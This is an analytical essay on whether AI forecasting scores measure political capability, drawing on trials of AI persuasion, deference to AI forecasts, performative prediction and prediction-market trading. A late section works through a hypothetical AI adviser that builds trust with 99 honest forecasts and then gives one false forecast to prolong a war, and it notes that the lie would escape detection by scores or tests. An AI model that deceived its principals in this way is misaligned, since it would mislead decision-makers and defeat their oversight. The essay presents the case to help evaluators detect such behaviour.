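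In 2026 Moore and colleagues repeated the test with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and compared its performance with the same human results. o3 won 65% of revealed games but only 6% of hidden ones, no better than chance. In the hidden games, o3 averaged 4.7 questions and 5.3 disclosures, while humans averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 disclosures. Disclosing that much risks revealing the facts that favour a rival proposal.

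Moore and colleagues interpret this as a sign that o3 has associative but not causal theory of mind. They acknowledge that weak planning, weak memory, or difficulty with such an uncooperative partner could produce the same scores.

### The same game with human targets

Two further experiments used people as targets instead of the program. In Experiment 2, the researchers assigned preferences to the targets and paid them a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those preferences. In Experiment 3, the targets used their own preferences, which they had given in an earlier survey, so the persuader could succeed by changing what the target wanted as well as what the target knew.

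| Experiment | Target | What it isolates | Hidden: humans / o3 | Revealed: humans / o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program | Discovering and using the target's beliefs and wishes | 29% / 6% | 22% / 65% |
| 2 | Person with assigned preferences | The effect of a human listener when preferences are fixed | 34% / 51% | 35% / 66% |
| 3 | Person with their own preferences | Persuasion that can also change preferences | 37% / 43% | 54% / 94% |

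With human targets, o3 outperformed human persuaders in every comparison, but the difference was significant only in the revealed versions. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions about what the target knew or wanted.

The researchers also calculated that, after those hidden conversations, the program would have picked the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was human or o3. Both were therefore succeeding in ways that would have failed in Experiment 1.

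Some of the reasons are harmless. If two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its original choice, but a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People also said what they were looking for without being asked. Judged by their assigned preferences, human targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so o3 did not succeed in Experiment 2 by talking people into mistakes.

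The 2026 paper's title is fair if it means that o3 can persuade people without first finding out what they think, but the results don't show that this information is useless. In Experiment 3, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's survey answers, which suggests that the answers helped a lot. However, the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the rise is no longer statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games. The original rules removed more than half of the experiment's games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers.

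### Changing beliefs without talking

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could create beliefs through actions. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It could send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but could not speak to them. One solution is to let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him out, and then move her.

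The test had 600 tasks, and 40 human participants attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the humans. Its success rate varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than the humans' did.

The researchers also turned each task into a set of prediction questions. The model read a story in which the goal had been achieved and had to say what each character believed. The table gives results, calculated from the paper's counts, for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

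| Model | Predicted all the beliefs correctly | Created all the beliefs through actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 had the lowest prediction score of these four models but was by far the best at creating false beliefs. It also succeeded through actions on 73% of the tasks whose prediction questions it got wrong. Some ability to predict may still be necessary, since two older Claude models got at most 10% of the prediction tasks right and almost never created a false belief. But among models that predicted reasonably well, the prediction score did not indicate which could create false beliefs through their actions.

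GPT-5's success in Slater and colleagues' test is weak evidence that the weakness in MindGames was temporary, because the test is closer to the revealed version of MindGames, in which o1-preview and o3 already did well. In that test, the model doesn't have to discover anyone's wishes, and the characters go wherever it sends them. On the hidden version of MindGames, o3 did no better than o1-preview. Neither team tested any model from 2026.

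The weakness looks fixable, because o3 was already good at choosing what to say once it had the information. A developer could train a model to ask questions before making its case. It would be surprising if the best current models still did no better than chance against the program, but nobody seems to have published a test of them.

### What makes chatbots persuasive

In MindGames, o3 persuaded people by giving them a lot of information. The same approach has also worked in much larger trials of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

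The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people 11.8 points further towards its side than a control group. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after participants had talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

The researchers then compared ways to make the models more persuasive. Post-training, listed in the table, is the further training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of text.

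| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Different post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

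Personalisation had the smallest effect. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training models on data that included age, ideology and party. No method of personalising added more than a point.

Tailoring helps only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose half of voters are commuters and half are parents. An argument about traffic moves commuters 12 points and parents 8, while an argument about schools moves commuters 8 and parents 12. Either argument alone moves the whole group by an average of 10 points, and giving each person the better argument for them moves it by 12. But if both arguments moved everybody by 10, a canvasser would gain nothing from knowing which voters were commuters and which were parents.

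The small gain from personalisation, 0.4 points, could therefore mean that people respond to political arguments in similar ways. It could also mean that the models used the personal information badly, or that it added little because people state their objections during the conversation. The gain measures only the value of knowing more about a person in advance and leaves out the value of adapting to what the person says.

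Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages. But people's ratings of a message may not reflect how much it changes their opinions.

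The number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness much better. Across different rhetorical strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. When told to concentrate on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, even though the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making more claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

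### AI against professional persuaders

Professional canvassers have had years to learn how people react. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with that experience could persuade as well as AI. In text conversations about British policy, AI moved people 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations for various causes in their careers. AI also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

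The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The coached debaters and the AI were equally persuasive when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, to match the debaters' length and speed.

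The AI's advantage depended on writing a lot very quickly. Without the limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and with them about 12. If it had been better at reading people, it should have kept some of its advantage when it wrote less. Reading people may not have helped the human persuaders either. They said they had relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

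This trial is also relevant to Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In its final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI clearly outperformed trained humans, but giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

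### Using predictions to choose a message

The case for a link between prediction and persuasion is stronger for predictions about messages than for predictions about individuals. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative group of people would respond to each version of the material, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the two. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including on experiments that were not public when its training data ended.

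In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the results of 78% of 276 economics experiments in real-world settings. Experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder to predict.

A campaign could use this ability to write many messages and send the one with the best predicted effect. Suppose that the true effects of the messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and that the predictions correlate with them at *r*. The expected gain from sending the message with the best prediction, compared with a random one, is then

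*r* × *s* × *m*,

where *m* depends on the number of messages and is about 1.63 for twelve.

| Spread of true effects (*s*) | Gain when *r* = 0.5 | Gain when *r* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.25 points | 0.2 points | 0.35 points |

Even excellent predictions of which messages will persuade people help little if the messages all work about equally well. This may be one reason political consultants can do their jobs despite barely beating chance at such predictions.

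The 0.85 correlation probably overstates how well GPT-4 could choose a message. It covers experiments on many topics, so a forecaster can do well by knowing which opinions are easy to change. A campaign has to rank messages on one topic, which is closer to predicting the results of a megastudy, a very large experiment that compares many ways of achieving the same goal. Across 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

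Bickley, an academic who wrote about the *Nature* version of the research, notes that GPT-4's estimates were about twice the size of the real effects. That error would make a forecast less accurate, but it wouldn't change which message a campaign chose, because doubling every estimate leaves the messages' ranking unchanged.

According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from a collection.

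The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most direct test of whether choosing replies by their predicted effect makes an AI more persuasive in live conversation. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, another model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the predictor chose one. With open models, this added 2.3 points of opinion change. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

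The replies the predictor chose contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain only about a seventh of the gain, so the replies were probably better in other ways too. With leading commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models wrote more consistent replies, which left the predictor less to choose between. This corresponds to a smaller *s* in the formula.

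Prediction therefore helps AI systems persuade, but the helpful kind is specialised. The predictor learned from tens of thousands of conversations how replies change opinions, and nothing suggests that it could forecast an election. A general forecasting test would probably not detect its skill at predicting changes in opinion.

Predicting how a message will affect a particular person is probably harder than predicting its average effect. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Tailoring relies on interactions, because it only helps if an argument's effect depends on who hears it. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) shows that models trained to predict behaviour can fail badly in experiments unlike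 those they learned from, and can even predict the reverse of the true relationship. A campaign using such a model in an unusual election might face the same problem.

### From changed opinions to votes

Nearly all of these results concern opinions that people reported minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. Changing those opinions counts as influence by Dahl's measure, but political influence usually matters because of what people do afterward.

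Opinions also tend to drift back after people are persuaded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their trials of expert persuaders, typically ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If a campaign got one voter in twenty to have such a conversation with the AI ten months before polling day, average opinion across the electorate would have shifted by about 0.1 points by the vote.

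Even when people act, an AI's effect on their opinions may be a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

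The researchers found correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 between the AI's effects on opinions and its effects on petition signing, based on only 15 and 8 conditions respectively. A moderate relationship could still exist, since an observed correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5. But they also found that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas it increased signing mainly among those who already had. A campaign trying to win over opponents may therefore need a different system from one trying to get its supporters to act.

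Evidence about elections is thinner. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. But the scale measures preference between candidates, not votes, and according to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

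Effects on actual voting tend to be much smaller. Political advertising realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, as Vargiu and Nai write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Campaign text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californians a neutral chatbot that answered questions about the state's 2024 referendums. People learned more from it than from an ordinary voter guide. It had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted, but it wasn't meant to persuade them.

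No published trial seems to have checked the effect of persuasive AI against official records of who voted. The closest recent work may be a field experiment with AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections. It measures trust in elections and belief in conspiracy theories, according to the University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026). CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that American campaigns were already experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

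The main obstacle for these campaigns may be getting people to talk to a chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods currently reach more people. An actor who controls a popular chatbot wouldn't have this problem because people already use it, an advantage that doesn't depend on skill at persuasion.

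### Where prediction might matter more

If an AI system can persuade people without predicting them well, a poor forecasting score is not evidence that it is politically harmless. The second premise of the argument for forecasting scores, that an actor needs foresight to gain influence, looks weak for mass persuasion. A system that can produce 37 relevant claims in a short conversation can change opinions even if it cannot predict which of them will persuade a particular person.

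The premise is more plausible for influence over a few powerful people. Participants in these trials were mostly strangers with little at stake, and many of them probably knew less about the issue than the AI did. A minister deciding whether to leave a coalition has her own advisers, already knows the main arguments and has reasons to hide what she wants. In MindGames, o3 almost always failed to persuade the rational program, which is unrealistic as a voter but resembles a guarded negotiator who answers direct questions and reveals nothing else.

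Evaluators could test whether prediction helps AI persuade powerful people by giving human targets expert knowledge, a real stake in the decision and a reason to conceal their preferences. They could then compare models that differ in how well they predict the targets' choices but write at the same speed and length. If the better predictors changed more decisions, prediction would matter for persuading powerful people even though it adds little to persuading the public.

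## How a trusted forecaster can gain influence

A minister might act on an AI system's forecasts because earlier ones came true, even if the system is poor at argument and negotiation. Its record would give it what French and Raven call expert power. Accuracy would then be a cause of influence, not just a sign of political skill. A forecaster could also gain influence by publishing forecasts that change events, or by trading on its forecasts and spending the profits, but all three routes require more than accuracy.

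### How far people follow an AI forecast

Researchers measure deference by how far people move towards advice. Someone who first estimates 60%, reads a forecast of 40% and settles on 52% has moved 40% of the way towards it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants moved about 41% of the way towards a personal AI's advice and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones.

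*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that AI advice changed participants' beliefs, but they kept giving weight to their own first judgement even though the AI was often more accurate. They seemed to give the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate. This suggests that a good record would earn a forecaster more deference, but only if it convinced people that the forecaster was accurate. The paper also describes an earlier study in which radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw AI predictions, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

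People also take advice from forecasters with no record. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Some participants had a GPT-4 assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, while others had one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had an older model that gave no forecasts.

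The deliberately bad assistant's forecasts were between 13% and 471% too high. Its users were nevertheless 28% more accurate than the control group, while users of the good assistant were 24% more accurate. One question about the Bitcoin network explains much of this result. Many participants seem to have confused the quantity it asked about with Bitcoin's price and given answers far too low, while the bad assistant's users tended to give higher numbers.

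Without that question, the good assistant improved average accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. But the median error, averaged over the remaining five questions, was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the bad assistant. The bad assistant apparently prevented some very large errors while making the typical forecast worse. Participants knew it only as an AI assistant and had little at stake beyond a small chance of a $100 prize. An official making an important decision might check the advice more carefully.

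### Governments and the forecasts they pay for

The US intelligence agencies that sponsored the superforecasting tournaments also ran their own prediction market. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines why the agencies had not systematically used these forecasts in their reports, although such platforms often beat traditional analysis. The study draws on interviews with 25 intelligence professionals and national security officials who knew the projects.

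The interviews pointed to three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of the platforms. For example, an analyst whose career depends on written assessments may have no professional incentive to cite a crowd forecast. These barriers have little to do with accuracy, so a more accurate forecaster could still face all of them.

fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* criticises the assumption that policymakers will use accurate forecasts once somebody publishes them. A report by Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers practical changes, such as moving forecasting platforms to a different part of the bureaucracy and improving how their questions are written. It also discusses Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting platform, as a possible model.

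AI could remove some of the obstacles. De Neufville argues that decision-makers struggle to use a single probability because they also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An AI forecaster can answer those questions immediately. It is also cheap and fast. Alexander got a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8, whereas he says a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

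He still thinks it is "hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously". He expects more success with rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that value quantitative reasoning and are heavily involved in AI safety. Through them, AI forecasts could soon affect AI policy and grants. A practitioner disputes this in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, claiming that even effective altruist organisations, which read forecasts and enter tournaments, rarely change their decisions as a result.

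If Alexander is right about who will listen, the most receptive audience wants forecasts about AI, a subject on which forecasters have done badly. He notes that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A forecaster can therefore earn trust by predicting elections and interest rates well, then unintentionally mislead people about AI.

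Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, has two concerns about relying on AI forecasts. First, forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, and some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that would make them. Second, people who leave forecasting to AI lose the benefits of doing it themselves. Scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen, and taking part in forecasting tournaments seems to reduce political polarisation.

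Officials who have worked through a question themselves have some chance of noticing that a forecast looks wrong. Those who only receive a number have to rely on the forecaster's reputation, which makes a misleading forecast more effective. Governments can still use accurate forecasts, but this is a good reason for officials to write down their own estimates before seeing the forecast.

### Forecasts that change the event

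A forecaster without access to any minister can still influence events by publishing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, including the very thing the forecaster was trying to predict. Let *f* be the published forecast and *g*(*f*) the event's probability after people have reacted to it. The forecast is exactly right when

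*g*(*f*) = *f*.

Suppose a finance minister has a 20% chance of resigning if nobody expects it. Colleagues abandon a minister they think is finished, so each percentage point in a trusted forecast adds half a point to the chance:

*g*(*f*) = 0.2 + 0.5*f*.

If the forecaster publishes 20%, the chance of resignation rises to 30%, so the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 40% equals the chance that results from publishing it. Publishing 40% doubles the chance from its original 20%, which is an influence of 0.2 on the resignation by Dahl's measure.

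The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that such reactions made authoritative economic forecasts impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how three later scholars answered him by showing that, in principle, there is always a forecast that matches the outcome it produces, provided that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Such a forecast exists even when other forecasts would defeat themselves. For example, a prediction of heavy traffic may send drivers elsewhere, but some intermediate prediction will match the traffic it produces.

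Performative prediction can also make the Brier score reward a false forecast over an honest one. In the resignation example, the forecaster's expected score is 0.24 if she publishes the correct 40%. If she publishes 0%, the minister has a 20% chance of resigning and her expected score is 0.20, which is better because lower scores are better. Like the lobbyist who could make a defeat less likely, she improves her score by making the event easier to predict, but she can do so just by publishing a false forecast.

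Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if people trusted it. For example, legislators may join a rebellion against their party leader only if they expect it to succeed. A trusted forecast of 10% could keep the chance of success at 10%, while a forecast of 90% could raise it to 90%. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so nobody could tell from the score that the forecaster had changed the leader's chances of keeping the job. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of calibration, but warns that these predictions are not always desirable.

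Election forecasts are the best-known possible case. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. One likely source of confusion is that a narrow lead can mean a high chance of victory. If a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote in a two-way race, and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. A voter who takes the 84% to mean a landslide may stay at home.

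A post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), questioned the turnout claim, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight criticised an earlier version of the paper. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* (2018) explains that the fall in voting occurred in a behavioural economic game. This is the main difficulty with the claim, because participants in a game don't have the loyalties, habits or sense of duty that bring people to a polling station.

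In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, the researchers acknowledge that their work can't show whether forecasts decided the 2016 US presidential election. Lower turnout changes a result only if it affects one side more than the other. That is conceivable here, because they found that these forecasts were especially prominent in outlets with liberal audiences, but showing it would require separate evidence.

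A forecaster doesn't have to be accurate to gain influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) shows this most clearly. Participants chose between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

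In one experiment, 42–45% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the second box. The AI had made no real prediction, and participants knew nothing about its record. In a separate test with hypothetical scenarios, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

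Naito and Shirado then repeated the game for five rounds with an AI that always made the same prediction. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to it. An observer who saw only the scores might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict people's behavior.

### Trading profits

Money is a more familiar source of power, and a good forecaster can try to earn it on prediction markets. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, puts the figure at roughly $1.9 million. That would mean doubling the money about every two weeks for seven months. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25% and prediction markets by similar margins.

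Alexander believes both founders, but neither seems to have published audited results. The stock-market result from the second company, FutureSearch, comes from a paper portfolio that leaves out commissions, borrowing costs and dividends, according to its results page. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a Kalshi portfolio that is also simulated. These results may show that the forecasts are good, but they don't show that anyone has made money from them.

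Published trials with real money have had mixed results. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026, and the models lost between 16% and 31%. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent using Google's Gemini 3 that turned $200 into $360.67 on Kalshi in 26 days, after fees. The return was 80%, or 24% without the three best and three worst trades. This is the closest result to a documented profit, but one of the researchers works for Kalshi, and the team says the trial was too limited to establish that the agent could make money reliably.

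Gu and colleagues also explain why accurate forecasters can lose money. On one public leaderboard, every AI agent lost money, although several were more accurate than the market. Profit depends on the size of each bet as well as the forecast. Suppose eleven contracts each cost 50 cents and pay $1 if a particular event happens. A forecaster correctly gives the first event an 80% chance, but gives each of the other ten 52% when the true chance is 45%. Her average Brier score is better than the market's because she is much closer on the first event and only slightly further off on the others.

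| How she bets | Expected result on the first event | Expected result on the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract on each event | +$0.30 | −$0.50 | −$0.20 |
| One contract for each point of disagreement with the market | +$9.00 | −$1.00 | +$8.00 |

Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market can expect to profit by betting in proportion to the gap between her forecast and the market price, if the market has enough buyers and sellers. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can also profit. If she forecasts 90% when the market price implies 50% and the true probability is 60%, her forecast is further off than the market's, but she still makes money on average by buying.

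A trader also needs starting capital and an account. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that customers of the investing app Public can now let AI agents trade on real-world events for them. The profits go to the customer, so the AI gains influence only if it can decide how to spend them or persuade the customer to spend them in a certain way.

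Hedrih reports that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per voter. At that rate, $1.9 million would pay to persuade about 25,000 to 40,000 voters, enough to swing a close local election. It would make little difference to an American presidential campaign. Markets with few traders also limit how much anyone can win.

### Ninety-nine honest forecasts and one lie

A forecasting test doesn't record whether a minister reads the forecasts, the public reacts to them or anyone bets on them. It also can't show what the forecaster would do if a false forecast served its purposes, because nobody acts on the answers in a test. A system that planned to deceive people later would have a strong reason to be as accurate as possible now.

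Suppose an AI adviser answers 100 questions for a president. It always correctly estimates the true probability, which is either 90% or 10%, and on 99 questions it reports this honestly. The last question is whether a rebel army would accept a peace offer. The chance is 90%, but the adviser reports 40% to prolong the war.

If the adviser had been honest on all 100 questions, its expected Brier score would have been 0.09. Lying on one question adds (0.4 − 0.9)² = 0.25 to the expected error on that question, which raises the expected average to 0.0925. That increase of 0.0025 is a tenth of the superforecasters' lead over the public on ForecastBench in 2024. Luck alone would typically move the adviser's score by about 0.024, nearly ten times as much as the lie does, so nobody could detect the lie from the score.

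The president's own first estimate is 60%, and he will make the offer if his final estimate is 50% or higher. The table shows his final estimate and decision.

| Adviser's report | He moves 41% of the way | He moves 65% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 72%, makes the offer | 80%, makes the offer |
| 40% (false) | 52%, makes the offer | 47%, makes no offer |

The lie fails if the president defers to the adviser only as much as people deferred to a personal AI in the 2026 experiment. If 99 good forecasts have led the president to move 65% of the way towards the adviser's estimate, the lie prolongs the war. The adviser's accuracy is therefore a cause of its influence, though the same record would change nothing if nobody consulted the system. A less trusted adviser could get the same result with a bigger lie, such as 20%, but would be more likely to arouse suspicion.

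The lie may never affect the forecaster's score. If the president makes no offer, nobody learns whether the rebels would have accepted one, and a tournament would normally cancel the question.

Evaluators could look for this behaviour by giving a model a goal and asking it the same questions twice, once as an ordinary test and once when it believes that a decision depends on its answer. A consistent shift towards answers that serve the goal would be a warning sign, though a model that recognised the test might hide it. The president could protect himself more simply by asking other forecasters, because the adviser's 40% would look strange beside several estimates near 90%. But the other forecasters would need access to the same intelligence, and a second copy of the adviser would probably give him the same dishonest estimate.

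## Whether forecasting scores add anything to measures of general ability

Newer and larger AI systems tend to be better at most things, so a system might forecast well and negotiate well without either skill helping the other. Evaluators already have measures of general ability, so a separate gauge of political capability is only worth having if it adds information to those measures.

### How to validate a proxy

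Psychologists have long had to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Some tests have an obvious criterion, as Cronbach and Meehl note in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer who tests how well applicants handle blocks can check whether the high scorers become good workers. When no criterion is fully adequate, researchers have to infer what a test measures from how its scores relate to many other things, which Cronbach and Meehl call construct validity.

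They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

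Political capability has no adequate criterion either, so forecasting scores would need a similar pattern of evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that such a pattern must include low correlations as well as high ones. A test should agree with other ways of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) but not too closely with tests of different traits (discriminant validity).

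Their classic example of failure is a social intelligence test that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. The average correlation of these parts with one another was 0.28, but their average correlation with three parts of a general test of mental alertness was 0.36. There was therefore little evidence that the social test measured anything separate from general ability. Measures of political capability could have the same problem, because much of social modelling involves recognising what other people think and feel.

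Campbell and Fiske also warn that two tests can agree just because they use the same format. For example, a model that reads questions carefully and avoids extreme probabilities would do well on questions about both elections and rainfall. Researchers have to measure more than one trait in more than one way to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the trait.

A new test should also improve predictions of some relevant outcome when added to existing measures, a property psychologists call incremental validity. If a general ability score already predicts which AI systems will be good political advisers, and adding a forecasting score doesn't help, the forecasting score is redundant. It might still rank the systems roughly correctly, but many other benchmarks would too.

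*Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies these ideas to AI benchmarks and adds content validity, which means that a test covers all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. ForecastBench lacks content validity as a test of political strategy because it includes no persuasion or bargaining, so people who defend it as such a test have to rely on correlations.

### How closely forecasting follows general ability

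Karger and colleagues compared the Brier scores of 17 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models with higher ratings tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.68. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9.

Forecasting accuracy also had a correlation of 0.67 with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, although the published p-value of 0.046 implies that only about nine models were compared. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to an improvement of about 0.028 in Brier score. That is slightly more than the superforecasters' lead over the public in the same study.

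Chatbot Arena is a rough measure of general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites evidence that companies distorted its rankings by reporting results selectively. Measurement errors like this usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. If Arena ratings correlate 0.85 with true general ability, a true correlation of 0.8 between forecasting and general ability would appear as 0.68 (0.8 × 0.85).

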